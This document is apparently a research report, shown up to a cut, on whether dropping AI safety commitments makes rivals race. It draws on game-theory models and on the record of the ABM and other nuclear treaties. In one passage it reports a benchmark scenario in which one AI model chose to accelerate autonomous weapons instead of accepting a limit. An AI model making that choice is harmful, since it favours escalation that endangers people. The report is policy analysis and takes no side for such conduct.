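# Does dropping a commitment to limit AI make rivals speed up?

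## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, dropped its 2023 promise to stop training and releasing more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Critics thought AI development would go faster as a result. *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, published by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development and the faster pace gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments again.

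In this report, a commitment is a public promise by a state or company to limit what AI it trains, deploys or permits others to use, whether or not the promise is legally binding. An exit occurs when a state or company openly ends its commitment. A rival accelerates if it builds faster, or builds something new, because of the exit and not for reasons it already had. Rivals are in a race when each speeds up in response to the others.

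The main difficulty is showing that a company sped up because a competitor dropped its commitment. Frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability available at the time, were already raising huge sums and releasing new models often in early 2026. A company that launches a stronger model after a competitor drops its commitment may only be doing what it had already planned.

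Most discussions of AI limits mention training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It gives a rough idea of how capable the model will be. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to an Anthropic co-founder cited by the Chinese outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He added that outsiders tend to overestimate the number.

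A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called its weights. Anyone with that file and enough computers can run the model without repeating the training, so a rival can catch up by stealing the weights as well as by developing its own model. When Anthropic (2026) announced its new policy, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that full protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

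### Kinds of commitment

A treaty binds states under international law and usually sets out how a party may leave and how much notice it must give. A political declaration is a joint statement by governments without legal force. The United States and nine partners signed one in November 2026 on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), though it did not limit anyone's models. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached a less formal understanding that month that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The only public evidence of it is the US Treasury secretary's account, and no written statement after the talks included the point, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A party could abandon such an understanding without anyone being able to tell exactly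 when.

Domestic law binds companies within one jurisdiction, and a legislature normally has to vote to repeal it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for example, require frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. An executive order directs the government's own agencies, and a later president can revoke it without a legislative vote.

Company policies are the easiest commitments to change. After the February rewrite, Anthropic issued three more versions of the same policy by 26 May 2026, and it didn't need consent from any government or competitor to do so.

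No treaty limiting AI capabilities has ever existed, so there is no direct evidence about leaving one. The nearest attempt concerns weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human involvement. In November 2026 the parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on such weapons. They did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a binding treaty, and a single objector can block a measure because the convention works by consensus, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Even a binding treaty would restrict only one use of AI, not the training of more capable models.

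Companies had made no more progress among themselves. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI developers adopt common limits, each promising not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, expressing interest and listing drawbacks of the proposed measure. By early December, no company had agreed to anything.

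The evidence on how rivals respond when a commitment is dropped therefore has to come from mathematical models of rivalry, treaties on missiles and warships, statistical studies and experiments, and the short record of weaker AI promises.

### Exit and breach

A party exits a commitment when it openly withdraws from it, lets it lapse or rewrites it. It breaches a commitment when it breaks it while still claiming to keep it. Rivals learn of an exit at once and can start responding then. They may not learn of a breach for years, depending on verification, which is how parties check that others are keeping their word. A breach therefore gives the party a longer head start, the lead it gains before its rivals respond. When rivals do discover the breach, they also learn that the party's other assurances may be worthless.

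In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argued that officially breaking Anthropic's commitments now was more honest than the likely alternative of silently breaking them later, and much better than a quiet edit just before a release. His judgement concerns Anthropic's conduct and leaves open how competitors would respond to the news.

Some commitments include a competitor clause, which lets a company weaken its safeguards if a rival has a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how Anthropic's clause broadened. The 2023 policy allowed loosening only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. A company that openly invokes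 such a clause neither exits nor breaches its commitment, because the commitment allows it. The clause also makes the February case less clear-cut than the headlines suggested, since the promise Anthropic gave up had always been conditional on what others did.

### What a rival can do

A rival that learns of an exit can respond in four ways:

- It accelerates, for example by starting a training run earlier, buying more chips than it had planned or reviving a project it had shelved.
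- It loosens its own limits and goes on building at the same speed.
- It changes nothing.
- It holds back, by slowing down or by tightening its own limits, perhaps because the exit has alarmed its staff or its government.

AI companies sometimes delay their work even though they compete, but slowdowns are about as hard to measure as accelerations. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it would postpone the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It was not responding to anyone dropping a commitment to limit AI. Its smaller-scale research continued in the meantime, so its overall progress was probably delayed by less than six weeks.

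Companies can weaken their safeguards for years without training any model sooner. People often mistake this loosening for acceleration, partly because the word "race" suggests speed. Anthropic uses "race to the bottom" to mean a situation in which competition pushes companies to weaken their safeguards.

Dropping a safeguard can save a company money, but it saves time only if the safeguard was what held the company up. Anthropic had activated its current protections, aimed mainly at people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons, in May 2025. It described their cost as reasonable and kept them under the new policy, but it dropped a promise to pause if it could not meet the requirements for more capable models. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused. If they are right, dropping the promise saved the company no time in February 2026,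 although it might do so later, when a stronger model would have triggered the old rule.

Williams and Freund also worry that some of the many companies that modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's will treat the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own without offering more transparency in return. The Center for AI Safety went further and inferred faster development from looser commitments, but it gave no measurement of the extra speed. The inference is plausible in some cases, because a company that drops a month of testing may well release its model a month earlier. If so, the effect should appear in release dates, training schedules or spending, since weaker wording in a policy document is not enough to establish it.

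### Three views of what exit does

Some people believe that dropping a commitment sets off a race. Their argument is roughly that a promise to pause gives competitors some assurance that the company will stop at a certain point. Once the promise is gone, competitors must plan for a rival that keeps going, so they speed up, and this justifies the next company in dropping its own commitment. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi makes the related argument that Anthropic induces others to race by racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He is criticizing the company's whole strategy, of which the dropped pledge is only a part.

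Some evidence suggests that companies copy each other's promises. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed. If promises spread by example, retreats from them might too. But Anthropic has a stake in this claim, and the spread of a type of safety policy doesn't show whether anyone trained models more slowly because of it.

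Others hold that the race is driven by other causes, such as investors' money, government demand and the wish to be first, and that competitors were already racing regardless of Anthropic's commitment. Kaplan made a version of this argument to *TIME*, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark Semafor also reported. thezvi comes close to this view when he endorses the description of Anthropic as having "stopped pretending" that there were points at which it would pause alone. He can consistently believe both that Anthropic's racing makes others speed up and that the end of this particular pledge changed little.

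Anthropic mostly argues instead that it would be more dangerous to stay bound by a commitment when its rivals are not. In its new policy, it says that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company therefore no longer promises to delay dangerous development if it believes it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, as The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026) reported. Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* says the policy's argument has "a kernel of truth" but is a spurious reason to stop leading by example, since political climates change and the pressure for safety rules is likely to grow.

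Anthropic's argument depends on the claim that rivals will move at much the same speed whether or not one company restrains itself. Those who think dropping a commitment only reveals an existing race make the same claim. If Anthropic's commitment had been slowing its competitors, dropping it would do more harm. Someone could still favour dropping it because they thought losing the lead would matter more. But the case for dropping it is much stronger if rivals do not react, so evidence on whether they do bears on all three views.

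### Four tests

Four questions help to distinguish a rival that sped up because another party dropped a commitment from one that happened to speed up at the same time. They apply equally to missile treaties and company safety policies.

1. Did the rival's change come after the exit? An effect cannot precede its cause, but a rival that sees an exit coming may move early, especially where a treaty requires months of notice. The date that counts is the one on which the rival could first reasonably expect the exit.

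2. Was the rival's programme already under way? The newsletter that reported Anthropic's exit also reported that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.4 and raised $110 billion. OpenAI could hardly have planned, trained and tested that model in the few weeks since 24 February. An existing programme can still grow because of an exit, so a larger budget or an earlier deadline is better evidence than the programme's existence.

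3. Did the rival name the exit as its reason in documents of the time? Budget requests, orders and internal memos from the period deserve more trust than memoirs. Public statements need care, because an exit is a convenient excuse for something a government or company already wanted to do. Silence is weak evidence in the other direction, since companies rarely publish their internal reasoning.

4. Did another cause act at the same moment? In the week Anthropic changed its policy, the US defence secretary gave it until Friday to open its technology to unrestricted military use or risk losing its government contract, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*. President Trump said on 27 February that the government would cancel the contract. If a competitor expanded its military work that spring, the Pentagon's demands would explain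 it at least as well as Anthropic's new policy on pauses.

These tests can rule out acceleration more easily than they can establish it. If a rival had fully funded and scheduled a programme before it could have expected the exit, the exit did not cause that programme. A change that passes all four tests is still only one case, and we cannot observe what the rival would have done if the commitment had stayed in force. When the results conflict, timing and earlier plans should usually count for more than stated reasons, because a government or company can invent a motive afterwards more easily than a budget line.

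## What game models predict when one side leaves

A game model lets us compare a rival's choice with the commitment in force to its choice without it, which real cases don't, but the model has to simplify drastically. The modeller lists each side's choices, assigns a number (a payoff) to how much each side values each outcome, and works out the rival's best choice before and after the other side leaves. The result depends almost entirely on the payoffs.

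### One choice, three sets of payoffs

Suppose two AI rivals each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to restrain their work or race. Let p be the probability that one rival assigns to the other restraining. When the other openly drops a commitment, p normally falls. The table gives a rival's payoffs under three assumptions about what it wants.

| What happens | Assurance game | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
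|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| It races, the other restrains | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| It restrains, the other races | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The assurance game is also called Stag Hunt, after a story by Rousseau. Hunters can trap a stag only if they all cooperate, but each may be tempted to chase a rabbit instead. Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that every hunter likes stag best but will still desert if he doubts that the others will cooperate.

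In this game, let p be the probability a rival gives to the other side restraining itself. A rival that restrains gets 4 if the other side does too and nothing otherwise, so it expects 4p. A rival that races gets 3 if the other side restrains and 2 otherwise, so it expects 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice when p is above 2/3. At p = 0.8, the rival expects 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing. If the other side's exit lowers p to 0.5, the rival expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it starts to race even though it still likes mutual restraint best. A fall from 0.95 to 0.7 would not have changed its choice, because p would still have been above 2/3.

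Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, give the general rule. Each side gets 1 if both show restraint and 0 if both race. A side that races alone gets g, and a side that shows restraint alone loses l. Restraint can hold only if each side believes the probability that the other always races (a "bad type") is at most (1 − g)/(1 − g + l). The assurance game above has g = 0.5 and l = 1 on this scale, so the threshold is 1/3, as before. Raising g or l lowers the threshold, which makes restraint more fragile.

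The trust also has to be mutual. If one side fully trusts the other but isn't trusted at all in return, the distrustful side races, and the trusting side foresees this and races too. A company that leaves a commitment with no plan to go faster could therefore end up going faster, because its rival no longer believes it will hold back. Even a high p doesn't guarantee restraint. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium, meaning neither side gains by changing its choice alone, however much the two sides trust each other's intentions.

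The Prisoner's Dilemma differs from this assurance game only in the payoff for racing alone, which is 5. Whatever the value of p, racing is now worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from holding back. Both sides race and get 2 each, though both would prefer the 4 each they would get by holding back together. In a single round, one side's exit doesn't change what the rival does, because the rival was going to race anyway. People who think Anthropic's competitors were already moving at full speed have something like this in mind.

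In Chicken, mutual racing is the worst outcome for everyone, perhaps because both sides expect it to end in an accident that ruins them. If p is the probability a rival assigns to the other side holding back, restraint is worth 1 + 2p to the rival and racing is worth 4p, so racing is better only if p exceeds 1/2. A commitment that puts p at 0.8 therefore encourages the rival to race. If the other side's exit cuts p to 0.3, restraint is worth 1.6 and racing 1.2, so the rival holds back.

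### Repeated rounds and slow detection

AI developers face the same decision with every new model, and this repetition changes the Prisoner's Dilemma considerably. Suppose each side values a payoff in the next round at d times the same payoff now. This discount factor d is between 0 and 1, and it is low for a side that is impatient or expects the contest to end soon. Suppose also that both sides hold back until one notices that the other has raced, after which both race permanently.

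A side that always restrains gets 4 + 4d + 4d² + … = 4/(1 − d). If it secretly races and the other side takes k rounds to notice, it gets 5 in each of those rounds and 2 in every later one, for a total of (5 − 3dᵏ)/(1 − d). Restraint therefore holds if 4 ≥ 5 − 3dᵏ, which means dᵏ ≥ 1/3.

With d = 0.8, four rounds of delay give 0.41, which is enough, and five give 0.328, which is slightly too little, so k can be at most 4. A more patient side with d = 0.9 would keep its word even if detection took ten rounds, while one with d = 0.5 would cheat if detection took more than one. Outsiders can see much less of an AI training run than of a missile silo, so k may be large for AI. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, likewise argues that whether reciprocity can work depends partly on the ability to tell cooperation from defection.

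The condition applies more to breach than to exit, because a party that announces its exit gives up most of its head start. If the rival can respond within the same round, k is zero and the leaver gets 2 a round instead of 4. A party with these payoffs would announce an exit only if something had changed. It may suspect its rival of cheating, now value a lead at more than 5, or think the contest is nearly over. The rival has to work out which reason applies, and most of them give it further reason to race.

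In the repeated game, unlike the single round, one side's exit can make the rival speed up, because the rival had been holding back in return for the other side's restraint and now stops. Anthropic had no such bargain with its competitors in February 2026, so they had no cooperation, in the model's sense, to withdraw.

Racing permanently after one defection is also a severe punishment if the defection might have been a mistake. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study a repeated assurance game in which one side sometimes mistakes restraint for racing. Two well-meaning rivals eventually learn that they can trust each other if both know when this has happened. But if only the mistaken side knows what it thought it saw, one error can start a long or even permanent conflict. If one side leaves openly, its rival knows what it did but may still misread its motive.

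*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on enforcing AI agreements through controls built into chips, comes close to modelling a dropped AI commitment. In the paper's model, two blocs have agreed to limit AI development. Without the agreement they would race, with a significant risk of a catastrophe that harms both, such as a great-power war or losing control of the AI systems. A bloc that defects improves its chance of winning the race, but both blocs lose the reduction in risk, and the other bloc can leave at once too if it detects the defection. A bloc gains from defecting only if the better chance of winning is worth more to it than the added danger, so the most stable agreement is the one that gives the first defector the smallest advantage. The paper calls the model simplistic, and it is little help in judging whether exit leads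 to a race, because it assumes that the race restarts.

*The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one technology, and in exchange the leader shares other discoveries with it. If the leader stopped sharing, the other country would lose its reason to abstain, even if the leader did not speed up.

### The security dilemma

Jervis uses the security dilemma to explain why states that are content with what they have arm against each other. Much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy large enough for that could also raid a neighbour's coast and cut off its colonies, so the neighbour had reason to worry whatever Britain intended. In the same way, a company that drops a pause pledge for fear of falling behind a careless competitor gives that competitor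 one more reason not to slow down.

Jervis thought that fear of being exploited was the main driver of the security dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does. Opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb believed that the United States was safe enough to let the Soviet Union get ahead for a time. Supporters answered that "if we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two sides disagreed about how dangerous it would be to come second, which is also a large part of the disagreement about advanced AI.

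Acemoglu and Wolitzky's results show that restraint can be easier when one side sees the other's move before choosing. In the assurance game, the first mover will restrain itself if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the other side is well-meaning. When both sides choose at the same time, that chance must be at least two in three. The advantage of taking turns shrinks if the second mover sometimes mistakes restraint for racing, and if this happens more than a quarter of the time, taking turns makes restraint harder. If this carries over to AI, an exit is less likely to set off a race when competitors can see what the leaver does next and could still catch up after a late start.

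Jervis contrasted two models of how conflicts grow, which have opposite implications for leaving a commitment. In the spiral model each side is mainly afraid and threats make the other more afraid, while in the deterrence model one side is an aggressor and concessions encourage it. According to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, states in both models wrongly expect their policy to make the other side comply. That policy is threats in a spiral and concessions when deterrence fails. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* gives misperception a smaller role. It treats the security dilemma as a rational foundation for the spiral, so two governments could read each other quite accurately and still end up competing.

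On the spiral view, dropping a commitment frightens a rival that would have been happy with mutual restraint, so the rival races. This is the assurance game with p falling below 2/3. On the deterrence view, a rival sees one-sided restraint as a chance to get ahead, and leaving the commitment may persuade it to stop, much as in Chicken. British policy in the 1930s supports the deterrence view. Leaders anxious not to provoke an unnecessary war treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and Jervis says the policy "helped destroy Europe". French policy in the 1920s may support the spiral view, because Jervis thinks France's quick, harsh reactions to Germany may have worsened hostility.

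People are poor at telling which case they are in, partly because their own good intentions seem obvious to them. In 1949 a senator suggested to Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, that only a nation planning aggression need fear the NATO treaty, and Acheson agreed. Anyone who believes this will take a rival's alarm as proof of bad intentions. A company that considers its exit clearly defensive could misread a competitor's response in the same way.

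### What an exit reveals

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, asks how a party that prefers mutual restraint can convince a suspicious rival. Stating the preference is not enough, since a party planning to exploit the rival would say the same thing. The party needs a costly signal, an action that an untrustworthy party would not find worth copying. Kydd's central result is that reassurance is possible if trustworthy parties will take bigger risks than untrustworthy ones to reach mutual cooperation.

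In an example using the table's payoffs, a trustworthy party has the assurance payoffs and an untrustworthy one has the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. Each side thinks the other is trustworthy with probability p, and both now choose twice. A trustworthy party restrains in the first round, and restrains again in the second if the other side also restrained in the first.

Over the two rounds, a trustworthy party expects 2 + 6p from starting with restraint and 4 + p from racing at once, so it starts with restraint if p is at least 0.4. An untrustworthy party could pretend to be trustworthy by restraining in the first round and racing in the second. It expects 2 + 7p from pretending and 4 + 3p from racing throughout, so it gains from pretending only if p is above 0.5. When p is between 0.4 and 0.5, only a trustworthy party restrains at the start, and its rival can safely conclude that it is trustworthy.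 With a single round, neither would restrain unless p was at least 2/3. Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain the difference by the value of keeping the option to cooperate later, which a party loses if it races first. Laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* support the direction of the effects in Kydd's theory.

An exit can work as a signal in the opposite direction, and its strength depends on who would have left. Suppose a rival thinks the leaver is trustworthy with probability 0.8. It also thinks that a trustworthy party would have left with probability 0.2 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.8. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, the rival should now believe that the leaver is trustworthy with probability

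(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5.

The same fall in p made the rival switch from restraint to racing in the assurance game. If trustworthy and untrustworthy parties were equally likely to leave, perhaps because investors would have forced either one to, the rival learns nothing from the exit and p stays at 0.8. An exit lowers p from 0.8 to below 2/3 only if an untrustworthy party was more than twice as likely to leave as a trustworthy one.

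By this reasoning, Anthropic's rewrite may have been a weak signal. Williams and Freund doubted that the company would ever have paused. If competitors doubted it too, their p was already low, and losing the pledge could not lower it much further. Rivals would learn far more from a broken promise that everyone had believed. They would also learn far more from a breach they uncovered themselves, since careful concealment is hard to explain without an intention to exploit.

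### Racing to the precipice

The models so far allow only restraint or racing. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how careful to be. Each team draws a random capability c between 0 and some maximum μ, then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins.

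Only the winning team's precautions affect whether there is a disaster. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge. If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), capped at 1 (full safety). Teams therefore take fewer precautions as enmity (e) grows, as more teams join, and as skill matters less compared with corner-cutting (a lower μ). If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so more capable teams take more precautions. If every team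 knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses its lead over the second team divided by e, so it takes few precautions when a competitor is close behind.

Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when there are two teams.

| What teams know | High enmity, skill matters more (e = 1, μ = 2) | Lower enmity, skill matters less (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
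| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. They cannot tell whether they are behind or whether a rival is close, so they have less reason to gamble. In the first column, the danger is higher when teams know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own, but the second column shows the opposite.

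Teams in the model make no commitments, so none can leave one. But Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams on better terms might agree to take more precautions than they would at equilibrium. If such an agreement collapsed, the teams would presumably return to the equilibrium through what the researchers describe as a ratchet, in which each team cuts its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts, until further cuts bring no benefit. An exit could also change what teams know, because many AI commitments require companies to publish what their models can do. If companies stop publishing this, they move from the bottom row of the table towards the middle one, and the danger falls in one column and rises in the other.

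Because a team's score is c − s, the model assumes that every cut in precautions makes the team faster. Real safeguards do not all slow a company down, so the model cannot show whether a company that weakened its safeguards also sped up.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the model by adding luck, so the better performer no longer wins for certain. A parameter m, which they call decisiveness, sets how much a performance lead raises the chance of winning. By their formula, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52.5% chance of winning when m is 1, about 65% when m is 6, and over 99% when m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a little corner-cutting then raises the chance of winning much more.

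The added luck also limits the finding that openness about capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, this holds only when m is above about 6. Below that, openness is safer, because a side that can see it is well behind has little reason to gamble.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' example of dangerous secrecy is the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev claimed that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the American total had passed 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly revealing how little it had. For the opposite case,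 in which disclosure speeds up a race, they cite the launch of Sputnik. It showed the United States that a close rival had moved ahead, and Eisenhower responded by making the delayed US satellite project a priority again. They offer only one case for each combination of secrecy and distance between the rivals, so the cases illustrate the model more than they test it.

An exit that also ends inspections or reporting could lead to acceleration, as the missile bluff did, because the rival would no longer know how fast the side that left is going and would plan for the worst. But the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues can't represent a larger effort. It holds each state's capability, budget and decision to take part fixed, so a state can go faster only by being less careful. The model therefore leaves out a rival that responds to an exit by buying more chips or hiring more researchers. Emery-Xu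 and colleagues also leave agreements for later research.

The gap between rivals matters in other models too. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. So if a leader that is far ahead drops its commitment, its rivals might barely respond for years.

### The disputed payoffs

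People who disagree about Anthropic's rewrite could all accept this algebra, because their dispute is about the payoffs. Two recent models of the race towards advanced AI reach nearly opposite conclusions because they assume different payoffs.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that an AI catastrophe would hurt all competitors, whoever caused it. The harm then cancels out of the conditions that decide when each competitor moves, leaving the fear that another will move first. The paper concludes that an arms race will follow. A rival with these payoffs would race whether or not anyone dropped a commitment.

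*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, a front-runner and a laggard each choose between a moratorium and a race. A country that races while the other pauses improves its chance of winning but accepts a safety level of 0.85, compared with 1 under a moratorium. How much its chance improves depends on σ, the uncertainty of the technology. For two evenly matched countries, racing alone raises the chance of winning from 50% to 73% when σ is 0.15, but only to 54% when σ is 1. Another parameter, W, sets how much worse it is to lose safely than to win. If σ is high or W is low, a country has little to fear from a rival that leaves the moratorium, and little reason to leave too. Nobody knows either value for superintelligence.

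Choosing which game to use is itself a judgement, and it changes the prediction. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests AI models on strategic dilemmas, treats capability races as Prisoner's Dilemmas, brinkmanship as Chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt. Dropping a pause pledge could fit any of the three. In one of the benchmark's scenarios, a defence minister with Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Even with the payoffs stated explicitly, Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limit.

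*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt are usually inadequate models of cooperation between states, and calls for better models of how states enforce agreements without a higher authority. This is a serious gap when modeling what happens after one side leaves, because the simple games omit most features of real commitments, such as notice periods, partial compliance and the chance to renegotiate.

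Decision-makers also choose which outcomes to consider. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that building was better on balance. He did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

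## Three lost nuclear treaties: the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START

Washington and Moscow have ended three nuclear arms treaties since 2001. Outsiders can count some of the weapons that governments build, unlike the payoffs in a game model, which nobody can observe. This lets us compare what each side built before and after each treaty ended. Only the ABM Treaty ended without an accusation of cheating.

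| Treaty | What it limited | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States left in August 2019, after accusing Russia of a breach |
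| New START, 2010 | Long-range nuclear warheads and the missiles and bombers that carry them | Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 |

### The ABM Treaty and the number of warheads

The ABM Treaty limited defensive weapons to slow the growth of offensive ones. A country deters a nuclear attack by being able to retaliate. If its opponent could shoot down most of the retaliating missiles, the country would want more missiles, or missiles harder to stop. The treaty let the United States keep up to 100 interceptors, which are missiles that destroy incoming warheads, around its missile silos in North Dakota.

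On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. He said the treaty kept the country from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue states" such as North Korea. Critics expected Russia to build more missiles in response. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, recall that Senator Carl Levin had warned of more nuclear weapons in Russia and many more in China. They wrote the study for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank, to refute the idea that American weapons programmes drive Russian ones.

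Vladimir Putin responded calmly at first, calling the decision mistaken but saying that Russia could counter American missile defences and that its security was not at risk. On 24 May 2002, before the exit took effect, he and Bush signed the Moscow Treaty. Each side promised to cut its deployed strategic (long-range) warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. Putin had pressed for a legally binding agreement on these cuts.

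Russia reportedly had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons when the United States left the ABM Treaty. By March 2026 it had about 5,420, including retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). This fall rules out a race to build more weapons, but it doesn't prove that the exit had no effect, because both countries had been cutting their arsenals since the end of the Cold War.

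Russia did retaliate in one way, by announcing in June 2002 that it would no longer observe START II, a 1993 treaty that banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. Trachtenberg and colleagues play this down, because START II had never entered into force and a report at the time called the announcement "largely symbolic". But multiple-warhead missiles have remained central to Russia's arsenal. By the estimates in Kristensen and colleagues' table *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*, Russia's land-based long-range missiles could carry 1,092 warheads, 1,012 of them on missiles that START II would have banned. It is uncertain whether Russia would ever have given up these missiles, since START II might never have entered into force even if the United States had kept the ABM Treaty.

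The United States built few interceptors. It deployed the first in 2004 and now has 44, in Alaska and California. In the Carnegie Endowment's *The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty…* (2021), nuclear policy specialist James Acton points out that the United States could have had roughly the same protection without leaving the treaty, by placing up to 100 interceptors in North Dakota. By his count, the system had succeeded in 11 of 19 tests, none of which involved several missiles arriving at once. Russia has 68 interceptors around Moscow alone.

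So Russia had little to fear from the interceptors that existed. But the treaty had also capped future ones, and Acton thinks these worried Russia and China, which feared that the United States would one day be able to stop their missiles and could then coerce them. Kristensen and colleagues also report that Russian leaders have long been convinced that American missile defence is a real future risk. Without the cap, Russia had to plan for what the United States might build over several decades.

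### The ABM Treaty and new kinds of weapon

On 1 March 2018 Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons, which he said Russia had developed in response to the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and the missile defences that followed. Kristensen and colleagues describe how four of Russia's new weapons have fared, as does *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

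| Weapon | What it is | Status in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Avangard | A glider that a missile releases to fly through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound | 12 deployed, the first in 2019 |
| Burevestnik | A nuclear-powered cruise missile | Russia claimed a 14,000 km test flight in October 2025, after nearly a dozen failures. Deployment is probably several years away |
| Poseidon | A nuclear-powered torpedo | In development |
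| Sarmat | A heavy missile to replace the Soviet-era SS-18 | Due in 2018, but none on duty by March |

We need to know when Russia began these programmes to judge whether the exit caused them, and the evidence is thin. Sarmat is the easiest case. It replaces a missile whose current version was first deployed in 1988 and is nearing the end of its service life, so Russia would have needed a successor anyway.

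The glider is harder to judge. Acton says Russia first tested it in about 2004, two years after the exit took effect, and he takes this as support for Putin's account. But such a weapon takes years to reach its first flight, so if the date is right, work probably began before June 2002 and perhaps before Bush gave notice. Trachtenberg and colleagues say that Russia was pursuing new offensive weapons well before the exit, but they rely on interviews with former American officials and give no programme names or start dates. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces whom they quote, attributes several Russian projects "initiated or resumed" after 2002 to the American missile defence effort. If Russia resumed an old project, both sides could be right, because the idea would predate the exit and the funding would have come after it.

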